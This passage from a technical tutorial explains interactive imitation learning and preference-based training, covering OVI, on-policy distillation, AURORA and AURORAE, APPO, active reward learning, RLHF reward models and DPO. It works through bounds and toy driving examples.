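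In the formal version, the teacher sees a string of m bits and uses a complicated function of it to choose between two safe actions of equal value. A third action leads to a bad state. A policy class that covers every such teacher needs at least 2ᵐ − m − 1 bits to tell its policies apart, which is over a million when m = 20. A class of value functions with two adjustable numbers also covers every such teacher.

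Their algorithm, OVI, needs only action labels. The true cost-to-go in the performance difference lemma is therefore unknown, so OVI prepares for the worst function in its class. For each decision t from 1 to T, it does the following:

1. Drive to decision t many times with the rules already learned for earlier decisions, and ask for the teacher's action in each state reached.
2. Find the cost-to-go function in the class that makes the learner's actions look worst compared with the teacher's.
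3. Shift the learner's probability towards actions that this function rates as cheap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same labels, then keep the average of the resulting rules.

If the class contains the teacher's true cost-to-go, the learner's excess cost is at most its value under the worst function in the class, which the repeated steps make small. But the number of labels required grows at least as fast as T⁵, and halving the permitted excess cost takes sixteen times as many labels, or four times as many with a variant of the algorithm.

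Viano and colleagues construct a family of two-decision tasks and a class of two value functions, one of which is always correct. Any method that uses only recordings still needs a number of them proportional to the number of states, while OVI needs one label from outside the teacher's usual states. The reason is the same as in the first LOLS counterexample, where a learner passes a rock on the side the teacher never takes and reaches an unfamiliar junction. Learning values makes this more likely, because the learner has no preference between two actions of equal value and may not take the one in the recordings. For learners that derive their policy directly from such value functions, Viano and colleagues give a case where the excess cost is at least 1/4 even with unlimited recordings.

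Immediate costs aren't enough for the learner, even when it can ask a teacher, because they identify the good states but not the actions that lead there. The cost-to-go identifies those actions.

The experiment used four standard control tasks: CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander and Pendulum. The teachers were trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had two hidden layers of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 or 2 units. In the main comparison, cloning and the value-based method SPOIL learned from 10 recordings, while DAgger and OVI learned from labels on 10 of their own attempts. Each setting had 50 runs.

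With 64-unit networks, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the networks shrank, and OVI did best at every size. In CartPole and Acrobot, learning values mattered more than asking the teacher questions, so SPOIL beat DAgger. In LunarLander and Pendulum, the two interactive methods, DAgger and OVI, did best.

This is good evidence that a small learner can gain from both changes together, but the evidence covers only small tasks. Unlike the version of OVI in the theorem, the one in the experiment trains a single policy for all decisions and mixes the teacher's own attempts into the data, which improved its results. Viano and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for language models, where small students and much larger teachers are common.

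### When the teacher scores every token

Language models are also where labels are cheapest. In on-policy distillation, the teacher model doesn't write anything, and it can score every token of the student's answer in one pass. The student then trains to lower the loss

E[Σₜ log(π(yₜ|sₜ) / π_teacher(yₜ|sₜ))], for t from 1 to T

where yₜ is the token the student wrote and sₜ is the prompt with the text so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the token adds log 50, or about 3.9. If the two probabilities are equal, it adds nothing. This loss is called the reverse KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning, the language-model version of behaviour cloning, instead applies log loss to text that the teacher wrote.

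As in DAgger, the teacher gives feedback in every state the student reaches. But the feedback is a probability instead of a single action, and the student trains only on what it has just written, not on the data from earlier rounds.

The loss also covers the whole answer, which can matter when the student can't do what the teacher does. In the earlier example of the two roads, DAgger followed the teacher onto a narrow road that the learner couldn't drive. Suppose the teacher takes the long road once in a hundred attempts. A student that takes the long road and then drives exactly like the teacher has a loss of log 100, or about 4.6. A student that takes the narrow road and makes three moves, each with a probability of one in a thousand under the teacher, has a loss of about 21, so the long road has the lower loss. The student loses this advantage if each update uses only a token's own score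 and not its effect on later scores.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, prove that recordings do badly in this kind of situation, even if the whole answer counts as one decision. Let C be the largest ratio between the probability that the best possible student gives to an answer and the probability that the teacher gives to it. In the worst case, any method that uses only n recordings has an excess cost of at least the order of

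C log|Π| / n

up to a maximum of 1. On the two roads C is 100, because 99 recordings in a hundred show a road the student can't drive. When the class contains an optimal teacher's policy, C is 1 and the problem disappears.

### Fine-tuning against distillation

Zhang and colleagues tested the realizable case, in which the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly. They trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a copy of the original model. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of maths problems, fine-tuning on the teacher's answers matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. Fine-tuning also needed far fewer samples than reinforcement learning, although the teacher first had to be trained with reinforcement learning.

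Fine-tuning fell well short when the teaching material came from outside the student's model family. On grade-school maths, the material came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of the problems. The experiment did not test distillation from that model, so it does not show that distillation would have succeeded.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. Their student and teacher were Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and the teacher solved 59.89% of the same kind of problems. All four versions of on-policy distillation did substantially better than fine-tuning. They also write that distillation beats fine-tuning in practice when the student and teacher have the same architecture, which conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' result. A student with the same architecture as its teacher may still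 be unable to reach the teacher's policy by training, and a teacher that started from the same weights as the student is unusually easy to copy.

A strong teacher doesn't always help a student much. Zhang and colleagues separately distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. The student's average score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as the teacher, but only to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

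Their explanation is that the teacher's probabilities reflect both correctness and other preferences, such as for short answers. The other preferences do no harm if all the good policies the student can learn satisfy them about equally, but they do if the student has to give up correctness to match them. In a toy example, an action is a point on a plane and is correct if it lies above the horizontal axis. The teacher aims at (−2, 2). A student that can aim only along the vertical axis picks (0, 2) and is right 97.7% of the time, while one that can aim only along the rising diagonal compromises on (0, 0) and is right half the time.

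A student can differ a lot from its teacher and still perform well. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it, and found that the two models differed by 29 percentage points in how often the word "wait" appeared in their answers, but by only 5.46 points in accuracy.

### Teachers that make mistakes

Noise in the teacher's actions is another reason to ask questions during practice, even if the class contains the right policy. In Sekhari and colleagues' construction, recordings of a noisy teacher are nearly useless over a long horizon. Sriraman and colleagues calculate how fast the problem grows. Their teacher follows a good policy, but with probability η it draws its action from a noise distribution. The learner is supposed to match the good policy without the noise.

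In the worst case, the noise multiplies the number of recordings needed by about (1 − η)^−(T+2). For η = 0.1 and T = 100, this is about 46,000, mainly because only one recording in about 38,000 is free of noise throughout. If the learner can ask questions and knows the level and type of noise, the number of attempts needed grows only with T² / (1 − η)².

Ordinary on-policy distillation doesn't solve this by itself. Sriraman and colleagues trained small models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, step by step. With a clean teacher, most methods worked, and students learned fastest with fine-tuning, as Foster and colleagues' theory suggests. With a noisy teacher, each token had a 20% chance of being random, and all tokens after the first error were random. Students trained with fine-tuning or ordinary distillation then learned nothing after more than a million interactions with the teacher. Students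 reached perfect accuracy with two variants in which they always wrote their most likely token. A likely reason is that a student that samples its tokens at random soon makes a mistake, after which the teacher's scores contain no information.

On the maths problems, the noisy teacher was the 1-billion-parameter model at a sampling temperature of 4, where it got every answer wrong. Of the two variants, only the one based on reverse KL learned anything from it. These levels of noise are extreme. The theory also assumes that the learner knows the noise, which is unrealistic, though Sriraman and colleagues prove a version without this assumption for teachers whose underlying policy is deterministic.

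### Checks before asking a teacher

Behavior cloning with log loss is the baseline that an interactive method has to beat. A practitioner can train it on half the recorded demonstrations, then on all of them, and each time measure the fraction of held-out demonstrations in which the learner disagrees with the teacher at least once. If doubling the data roughly halves this fraction, more demonstrations will probably be enough. If the fraction barely changes and the learner also fails to fit its training data, the policy class may be too small or the teacher may be inconsistent.

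Asking the teacher twice about the same state helps separate the two causes. If the answers agree, a larger network or better sensors may be enough. If the learner has to stay small, as on a robot or a phone, questions during practice are more likely to be worth asking. If the answers differ but the options are equally good, the learner needs to know which differences matter, and that favours measured costs or a value-based method over more labels.

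Next, the teacher can take over in some of the states where the learner has just made a mistake. The cost added by the mistake gives a rough estimate of u. If the teacher usually recovers within a few decisions, labels from those states are valuable. If the teacher can't recover, as after driving off the cliff, recording careful driving near the edge would be a better use of the teacher's time.

The last check is whether labelling one of the learner's attempts takes less work than recording a demonstration. Where the learner can represent a consistent teacher, theory gives no general reason to expect a labelled attempt to help more than a recorded demonstration, so asking is worthwhile only if labelling takes less work. It often does when the teacher is a language model that scores a finished answer in one pass. A person who has to label a robot's attempt state by state may need longer than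 to demonstrate the task again.

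## Asking only which of two actions is better

A teacher who can't name the best action, or can't take the controls, may still be able to compare two actions. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (the published version of a 2023 paper by Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues) describes a learner that receives only such comparisons, without the teacher ever acting or anyone measuring a cost.

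The method builds on the dueling bandit. In a bandit problem, the learner makes the same decision repeatedly and sees results only for the actions it tries. In a dueling bandit, it proposes two actions each round and learns only which is better. The contextual version adds a state that varies between rounds and can affect which action is best. AURORA (Active preference qUeRy fOR contextual bAndits) is an algorithm for this one-decision problem, and AURORAE combines T copies of it into a learner for whole attempts.

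### From costs to answers

Suppose the learner asks about actions a and b in state s. The teacher prefers a with probability

φ(Q(s, b) − Q(s, a))

where Q is the teacher's own cost-to-go and φ is the link function. The link must satisfy φ(d) + φ(−d) = 1, so the order of the two options doesn't matter and equally good options get a coin toss. A common choice is the logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), which gives the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. A straight line, (1 + d) / 2, also qualifies.

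The theory requires differences in cost-to-go to lie between −1 and 1, so the costs at the cliff bend need rescaling. They are 2 for left, 3 for straight and 10 for right, and dividing by the largest gives 0.2, 0.3 and 1. With a logistic link, the teacher then prefers left to straight with probability 0.525 and left to right with probability 0.690.

Telling a preference probability of 0.525 from a coin toss takes roughly 1,500 answers to the same question, the number at which the excess of 0.025 over 0.5 reaches 1.96 standard errors. For 0.690, about 27 answers are enough. With these sample sizes, a test at the usual 5% level would detect the preference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many answers.

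The link and the scale make a large difference:

| Link function | Chance that left beats straight | Answers | Chance that left beats right | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, scaled costs | 0.525 | 1,500 | 0.690 | 27 |
| Straight line, scaled costs | 0.550 | 380 | 0.900 | 6 |
| Logistic, original costs | 0.731 | 18 | 0.9997 | 4 |

The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two actions. If the drive had 100 decisions and the noise depended on costs divided by 100, left and straight would differ by 0.01, and the first entry would rise to about 150,000.

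Sekhari and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained its early assistant InstructGPT on only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback. A learner therefore can't ask for 1,500 answers per state. It has to apply what it learns in one state to similar ones and avoid asking questions it can already answer.

### How AURORA decides whether to ask

AURORA works with a class F of preference functions. For any state and two actions, each function f gives an estimate f(s, a, b) of how much more b costs than a. In each round i from 1 to N, AURORA goes through five steps:

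1. Observe the state and keep every function in F that is still consistent with the earlier answers.
2. Find the action that each remaining function ranks first. These actions are the candidates.
3. If there is only one candidate, take it and skip the remaining steps.
4. Otherwise, draw two candidates at random and ask which is better.
5. Use the answer to update the current estimate fᵢ by online regression.

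A function f counts as consistent if

Σⱼ [f(sⱼ, aⱼ, bⱼ) − fⱼ(sⱼ, aⱼ, bⱼ)]² ≤ β

where j runs over the rounds with a question and fⱼ is the estimate that the learner held just before that question. The tolerance β is large enough for the true preference function to survive with high probability.

At the bend, the early functions give conflicting rankings, so all three actions are candidates. After some answers, every remaining function may rank right below left, while a few still rank straight first. Right is then no longer a candidate, and the learner asks only about left and straight. Once all the functions rank left first, the learner stops asking, even if the functions still differ on how much worse straight is. RAVIOLI uses the same principle for action labels.

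The draw in step 4 depends on how much the learner may have lost so far. AURORA calculates the width, which is the largest disagreement between two remaining functions about any pair of candidates. No candidate can cost more than this above the best action. As long as the sum of the widths stays below γ = √(|A|N/β), where |A| is the number of actions, every candidate is equally likely. After that, AURORA switches to inverse gap weighting, which gives an action a probability of

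1 / (|A| + γg)

where g is its estimated extra cost compared with the apparent best action. The apparent best action gets the remaining probability. If the estimates are correct and γ is 10, AURORA draws straight with probability 1/4, right with 1/11 and left with about 66%. If γ is 100, left gets 91%. This formula applies when preferences are differences in cost. For other preference functions, AURORA finds the probabilities by solving a convex optimisation problem.

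AURORA draws the two actions independently, so they can be the same. With three equally likely candidates, this happens in a third of the questions, and the answer is then a coin toss. An implementation could presumably skip these questions.

### One learner for each decision

AURORAE gives each of the T decisions its own copy of AURORA. In each attempt, copy t receives the state at decision t, proposes two actions and decides whether to ask the teacher which is better. AURORAE then takes one of the two actions at random, whatever the teacher's answer, and passes the next state to copy t + 1.

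The teacher doesn't have to answer during the drive, because the answer doesn't affect the action and each copy makes only one decision per attempt. The teacher could go through a recording afterwards, as long as the answers arrive before the next attempt. This is a practical advantage over AggreVaTe and some versions of DAgger, which require the teacher to take over.

Like AggreVaTe, AURORAE has to try bad actions. Whenever it queries the teacher about left and right at the bend, the car goes over the cliff half the time, even though the teacher could have compared the two actions without the car taking either.

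The states that copy t sees keep changing, because the earlier copies are still learning. AURORA's guarantee still applies, because it holds even if an adversary picks the states. The performance difference lemma then adds up the losses from the T copies, which is why the teacher has to compare actions by its own cost-to-go.

Using a separate copy for each decision also wastes the teacher's answers. If the bend comes at the third decision in one attempt and the fourth in another, what copy 3 learns about it doesn't help copy 4. A single network for all decisions would avoid this, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

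### The gap and the eluder dimension

The gap Δ is the smallest difference in the teacher's cost-to-go between the best and second-best actions, over all states and decisions. At the bend, Δ is 0.1 on the scaled costs. A single state where the two best actions differed by less than this would lower Δ for the whole problem.

The eluder dimension d, which also appears in RAVIOLI's bound, measures how many questions can each reveal something new. A question depends on earlier ones, at a precision ε, if any two functions in F whose squared differences on the earlier questions add up to at most ε² also agree on this one to within ε. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no question depends on the ones before it, at some fixed precision of ε or coarser. At a single bend with three actions it is roughly 2, because the cost differences between left and straight and between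 left and right determine the difference between straight and right.

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, AURORAE's regret over N attempts is at most

T · min{√(|A|Nβ), |A|²β²d/Δ} − N·G

and the number of questions is at most

T · min{N, |A|³β³d²/Δ²}

G is the one-step improvement from AggreVaTe's guarantee, averaged over the attempts. The regret counts the cost of the learner's experiments too.

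The gap Δ limits the number of questions AURORA asks. If AURORA still has two candidate actions, some remaining function ranks the wrong one first. The true function, which also remains, puts that action at least Δ behind. The two functions therefore differ by at least Δ on this pair, and asking about it gives strong evidence against one of them. AURORA can ask about such pairs at most (4β/Δ² + 1)d times. Because it draws pairs at random, it may have to ask about other pairs first, which multiplies this bound by about |A|².

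When two actions are equally good, there is no gap between them. In the earlier example, where the car can pass the rocks on either side, the teacher answers at random, so functions that slightly favour left and functions that slightly favour right can both remain candidates indefinitely. AURORA then keeps querying the teacher about a choice that makes no difference. Its √N bound on regret still holds, and Sekhari and colleagues prove a version of the other bounds with an extra term for the number of rounds in which the best two actions are nearly tied.

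### What the bounds guarantee in practice

The constants hidden in β are large. With a logistic link, 1,000 rounds and a 5% chance of failure, the published formula makes β at least 3,400. No squared difference between two functions can exceed 4, so AURORA can't discard any function before it has made roughly 850 queries. Anyone using the algorithm would have to set a lower tolerance and give up the guarantee.

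For the same reason, the guarantee that the learner beats a poor teacher applies only after very many attempts. If teacher B wastes 0.1 at one bend in a ten-decision drive, the average learner provably beats B once T√(|A|β/N) falls below 0.1. Even without the omitted constants, this takes over a hundred million attempts. AURORAE may learn much faster, but Sekhari and colleagues report no experiments that would show it. The first version of the paper lists practical implementations as future work.

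The theory also works poorly for very consistent teachers. If the answers follow the original costs at the bend, as in the last row of the table, the link is ten times as steep on the scaled costs. It is then almost flat near −1 and 1, where the teacher nearly always gives the same answer. β depends on the flattest part of the link, so the √N bound becomes about 380 times looser, even though the learner needs far fewer answers from this teacher to choose between left and straight.

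AURORA's bounds depend on N and Δ in nearly the best possible way. In the one-decision problem, every algorithm has regret of at least order √(|A|N) on some instance. Any algorithm that always achieves this rate must also ask on the order of |A|/Δ² questions on some instance with Δ = √(|A|/N), which is a constant fraction of the rounds.

The bounds scale much less favourably with the number of actions. For dueling bandits without states, the best possible regret with a gap is of order |A|/Δ, while AURORA's bound becomes |A|³/Δ. The extra factor of |A|² is 9 for three steering actions and 2.5 billion for a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens. Sekhari and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis or a better algorithm could remove it.

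### Finding the best action without its value

If the cost-to-go of every action in a state rises by the same amount, the differences between actions stay the same, and so do the teacher's answers. A teacher with costs of 2, 3 and 10 at the bend gives the same answers as one with costs of 32, 33 and 40. Comparisons therefore can never show that steering left has a cost-to-go of 2.

The learner doesn't need this number to choose an action, because each bracket in the performance difference lemma is a difference between two actions in the same state. If the link function is known, the learner can also estimate the size of that difference from the preference rate. Under a logistic link, a preference rate of 0.525 corresponds to a difference of log(0.525/0.475), or about 0.1.

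AURORAE does need more information to judge its own progress. Teachers A and B have the same costs-to-go at the bend, so they give the same answers about which action is better, but A steers left there and B steers straight. AURORAE learns to steer left with either teacher. It then matches A if A was the teacher, or beats B by 1 on the original scale if B was, and comparisons between actions can't show which happened.

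One action label would identify the teacher, but no number of labels from B would reveal that left is better. Neither kind of feedback provides all the information in the other, although Sekhari and colleagues call comparisons a "somewhat weaker query mode" than DAgger's. Comparisons show which action is best if the teacher takes over afterward, while labels show what the teacher would do.

A learner that can measure costs can also derive comparisons from them. To prove their lower bounds, Sekhari and colleagues turn an ordinary bandit problem, where each action earns a reward of 0 or 1, into a dueling one. The learner tries a and then b, declares the action with the higher reward the winner, and tosses a coin if they tie. Action a then wins with probability (1 + rₐ − r_b) / 2, where rₐ and r_b are the average rewards, which is the straight-line link. An algorithm that beat the lower bound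 for comparisons would therefore also beat the known limit for rewards.

If the road and the teacher are predictable, measuring the costs of all three actions at the bend takes 27 decisions from the teacher, nine after each action. With comparisons alone, under the logistic link on scaled costs, establishing just that left is better than straight takes about 1,500 comparisons.

However, better answers can't replace acting in the environment. Li considers a teacher who returns its exact value for any state and action. A learner that only queries this teacher and never acts still needs on the order of |S||A| queries, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. It doesn't know where its actions lead, so it has to learn the right action in every state. The same limit applies to comparisons, because their answers can be computed from the exact values.

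### What the teacher has to foresee

AURORAE's teacher never takes over, but it has to compare actions as if it were about to. In the earlier tunnel example, B always turns round once inside, so B should prefer to stay on the road, judging by its own cost-to-go. But someone asked "which is better?" may imagine a good driver who goes through the tunnel, and prefer to enter.

This does no harm if the teacher always imagines a perfect driver. The performance difference lemma then compares the learner with that driver, a higher standard. Mixing the two does cause harm. If B imagines a perfect driver at the entrance but itself driving once the car is inside, the learner enters the tunnel and turns round, which is worse than either staying out or driving through.

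A teacher that consistently judges actions by its own driving also passes its limitations on to the learner. With the slow teacher C from the LOLS example, AURORAE would make the same mistake at the bend as AggreVaTe.

### Is the guarantee as good as AggreVaTe's?

The claim that AURORAE's regret bound matches AggreVaTe's comes from the abstract of the first version. The published abstract uses "matching" only for the ability to outperform a poor teacher, and the text calls the worst-case bound "similar". Written as average excess cost per attempt, again without constants, the two are

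AggreVaTe: T(ε_class + ε_regret) − G

AURORAE: T√(|A|β/N) − G

The bounds for AggreVaTe and AURORAE both include the full one-step improvement G, so the claim about outperforming the teacher holds. The important difference is that AURORAE's bound omits ε_class by assuming it is zero. Its guarantee is therefore realizable, meaning that F must contain the true preference function, whereas AggreVaTe's is agnostic.

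If F, the set of candidate functions, doesn't contain the true one, AURORAE can fail in a way that AggreVaTe can't. The teacher's answers may eliminate every function that ranks the best action first. AURORAE is then left with a single candidate action, which is wrong, and takes it without asking, so it never gets an answer that could correct the mistake. AggreVaTe keeps measuring costs however certain its learner is.

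AURORAE also requires a known link function. In a single state, a wrong link distorts the estimated size of a difference but not its direction, as long as the assumed link is also increasing. Across many states that share one preference function, these distortions can combine to produce a wrong ranking. The preferences must also be transitive, meaning that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. Any single teacher who compares costs has transitive preferences, but majority votes among several teachers may form a cycle.

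Halving AURORAE's bound on average excess cost takes four times as many attempts, whereas halving the corresponding term in AggreVaTe's regression theorem takes sixteen times as many. AURORAE's faster rate depends on stronger assumptions, so it is not evidence that a learner learns faster from comparisons than from costs.

Computation is also an obstacle. For preference functions that are linear in d features, the total running time is roughly proportional to dN|A|. For other convex classes, Sekhari and colleagues outline a method that repeatedly solves regression problems. Neural networks are not convex in their weights, and even the list of candidates in step 2 is hard to compute for them.

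The two guarantees are therefore similar in form, but only for a learner whose model of the teacher is correct. They do not show that a practitioner could replace measured costs with comparisons and expect the same results.

### Removing the number of actions

A bound that grows with |A|³ is too large to be useful for a language model, which has a huge number of possible answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) removes this factor for problems with a single decision and a linear reward, meaning that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action, with unknown weights.

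APPO (Active Proximal Policy Optimization) estimates the weights from the teacher's earlier answers. In each round, it draws one action uniformly at random as a baseline, then picks the action that could plausibly beat the baseline by the most. If the earlier answers already determine the difference between the two well enough, it doesn't query the teacher. Otherwise, it redraws the second action from its current policy, queries the teacher, and updates the policy.

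Up to constants and logarithmic factors, APPO's regret is at most d²/Δ, and it makes at most d²/Δ² queries. Ji and colleagues calculate that this query bound is smaller than AURORA's by a factor of |A|³. For linear functions the improvement is larger, because β also grows with d.

However, APPO has to know Δ in advance or try several values. Its regret covers only one of the two actions. The other, the baseline, is random in every round, however much the learner has learned, so counting its losses would make the regret grow in proportion to N. Leaving those losses out may be acceptable when a user sees two answers and keeps the better one, but a regret that ignores them would be useless in AURORAE, which carries out one of the two proposed actions at random.

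For language models, Ji and colleagues adapt the idea to DPO in a method called ADPO, which treats a complete answer as one action. When the model is confident which of two answers people would prefer, ADPO trains on the model's prediction. It uses human preferences only in the other cases. On a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, ADPO used about half of the preferences and scored 0.35% higher than DPO on a collection of language benchmarks. The score difference is negligible, so the useful result is the reduction in feedback. A later version of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) acknowledges that the theory for APPO doesn't directly apply to ADPO.

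### Eight questions on a motorway

People's comparisons can be useful during a drive if the learner has already learned most of the task. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) first train a robot on many versions of a task, each with its own reward function. For driving, these reward functions represent different preferences about lanes, speed, acceleration and following distance. The robot therefore starts with a cost-to-go for every action under every set of preferences, and only has to infer which set its passenger has.

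The passenger compares two actions in the current state. The model for the answers is again logistic, but it uses the cost-to-go under the best policy for the passenger's preferences, so the passenger doesn't have to predict their own driving errors. After each answer, the robot updates the probability of every set of preferences.

The learner asks the teacher to compare two actions only when the expected benefit of asking exceeds a threshold. Suppose a car is stuck behind a slower one, and its passenger is equally likely to be hurried or cautious. For a hurried passenger, overtaking costs 1 and slowing down costs 3. For a cautious passenger, the costs are reversed. Without asking, the learner has an expected cost of 2 whichever action it chooses. If the teacher's answers follow a logistic model, a cost difference of 2 makes them correct about 88% of the time. Following the answer lowers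 the expected cost to about 1.24, so the expected benefit of asking is about 0.76.

This rule avoids AURORA's problem with equally good actions. If the car can pass a rock equally well on either side, whatever the passenger prefers, the answer wouldn't help, so the robot doesn't ask.

In a study of simulated highway driving, 22 people taught a car using three methods, with five drives for each. The car could change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. In one comparison method, people chose the better of two actions when the value of the best action was uncertain, and in the other they did so at random moments.

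| | Value of the answer | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
| Repeated questions | 0.00 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.94% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Share of time in preferred lane | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7) | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |

The uncertainty-based method mostly repeated its previous query. A situation can remain uncertain even when the answer to that query isn't useful. The gain in speed adherence is clear, but the differences in lane adherence are within the margin of error. Of the five survey questions, only the one about asking at important moments showed a statistically significant lead over the uncertainty-based method.

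About eight answers were enough here because each one helped identify preferences that applied to the whole drive, whereas AURORAE has to learn the preference function itself. Needing so few answers also depended on the robot's earlier training on numerical rewards, which AURORAE does not use.

### When there is no short list of actions

People can easily compare lane changes, but not the joint movements of a robot arm. Myers and colleagues also had a real arm push a cup to a target using a policy trained in simulation, but a program answered the questions. They ran the real arm only from starting positions where the method had worked in simulation. The test shows that the learned behaviour can transfer to a real robot, but it doesn't show that people can compare the robot's actions. They suggest showing people a simulation of both options. They also note that their method needs immediate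 answers, which is a problem in city traffic.

Even a perfect answer tells the learner little when actions vary continuously. If a steering angle of 10 degrees is better than 20, the best angle might be 12 degrees, zero or a turn the other way. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) points out that many policies can satisfy the same comparison, which leaves most of the action space unconstrained. Its method uses corrections from the teacher instead, and each correction defines a set of desirable actions. The teacher doesn't have to supply the single exact action that behaviour cloning demands, and the learner gets more information than a comparison would give, but the teacher must again be able to suggest an improvement.

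## Asking only which of two whole attempts is better

A teacher that compares two finished drives doesn't have to predict who will drive or how well, and it doesn't have to be able to drive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models on people's preferences, uses such comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

### From comparisons to a reward model

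Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this approach up to large neural networks. Their method runs three processes side by side:

1. The learner practises, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to lower the predicted cost.
2. The teacher watches pairs of clips from these attempts and says which is better.
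3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict costs that fit all the answers so far.

With language models, developers usually work in separate stages. They collect comparisons of a fine-tuned model's answers, fit the reward model once, and then optimise the policy against it.

The reward model predicts a cost for every decision, and Ĉ is the sum of these costs over an attempt. (Most papers predict rewards, hence the name, but only the sign differs.) With the logistic link function,

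P(attempt 1 is preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂))

The reward model trains with log loss on the teacher's answers. If the predicted costs are 2 and 3, the model assigns a probability of 0.731 to the teacher preferring the attempt with cost 2. The loss is 0.31 if the teacher prefers that attempt and 1.31 if not.

Christiano and colleagues also assume that a tenth of the answers are random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. With this assumption, a mistake on a pair with predicted costs of 2 and 10 adds 3 to the loss instead of 8.

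### What the answers can't determine

As with comparisons of actions, adding the same amount to the cost of every attempt doesn't change which of two attempts is better. With language models, that amount can even differ between prompts, so comparisons can't show whether an answer to one question is better than an answer to another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding these amounts doesn't change which policy is best.

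The answers also don't settle how cost is divided among the decisions within an attempt. A car that goes over the cliff with ten decisions left has a cost of 1 at each of them, but a reward model that puts all 10 at the bend and 0 afterwards fits the answers equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much remains undetermined even with unlimited answers. Cost can still be moved from one decision to the next if the amount moved depends only on the state between them, and this never changes the best policy. Costs in states that no attempt can reach can take any value, which matters if a developer reuses the reward model on a road that opened after training.

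The teacher's errors are useful, because a teacher who never errs reveals only the order of the attempts, not how much they differ. Suppose a safe road takes 3 hours, and a risky one takes 2 hours half the time and 10 the other half, for an average of 6. If the 10 hours were 3.5 instead, a teacher who never errs would rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the risky road would average 2.75 hours and be the better choice.

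*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that comparisons can't identify the best policy in such cases, or when the link function is unknown, even if it is known to be one of two functions. A teacher that could compare the roads, including their risks, could identify the better one, but two finished drives show only one outcome each.

### Skipping the reward model

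Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the objective that RLHF normally uses,

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The KL term is the same divergence as in on-policy distillation, but with a reference policy π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model before RLHF, in place of the teacher. λ sets the size of this penalty (most papers call it β). The best policy under this objective has a known form:

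π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would take a sum over every possible answer, but Rafailov and colleagues turn the equation round:

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x)

A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. If the teacher preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss for that pair is

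−log φ(λ log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − λ log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)))

where φ is the logistic link. With λ = 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other has an implied reward difference of 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. The implied chance that the teacher prefers y₁ is then 0.535. The size of each update is proportional to the remaining 0.465, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly count for more. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

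With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. It is also much simpler to run, because the learner doesn't generate any text during training. This also makes DPO more like behaviour cloning than DAgger, since the comparisons cover answers that an earlier policy wrote, even if the current policy would write different ones.

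### No teacher to match

AURORAE compares the learner with its teacher. When the teacher only judges finished attempts, it may have no policy of its own. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, therefore use the best possible policy as the standard. In each round i the learner runs two policies, πᵢ and πᵢ′, and gets one answer. In terms of costs, the regret over N rounds is

Σᵢ [(J(πᵢ) + J(πᵢ′)) / 2 − min over π of J(π)]

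AggreVaTe missed the shortcut through the tunnel and sent the learner down a narrow road that only the teacher could drive. Both problems go away if the learner finishes its own attempts without using the teacher's policy, because the teacher then prefers a drive through the tunnel to a drive around it, and a safe trip on the long road to a fall from the narrow one.

However, the learner has to get through the tunnel by itself at least once before anyone can prefer that attempt. Demonstrations, action labels and teacher roll-outs can all lead a learner to good behaviour it hasn't found yet. Comparisons of the learner's own attempts can't save as much as an optimal teacher's costs did in Sun and colleagues' binary tree, because a program could compute those comparisons from the rewards that an unaided learner already sees. Language model training avoids some of this exploration by starting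 from a model that already writes reasonable answers.

### One answer for a hundred decisions

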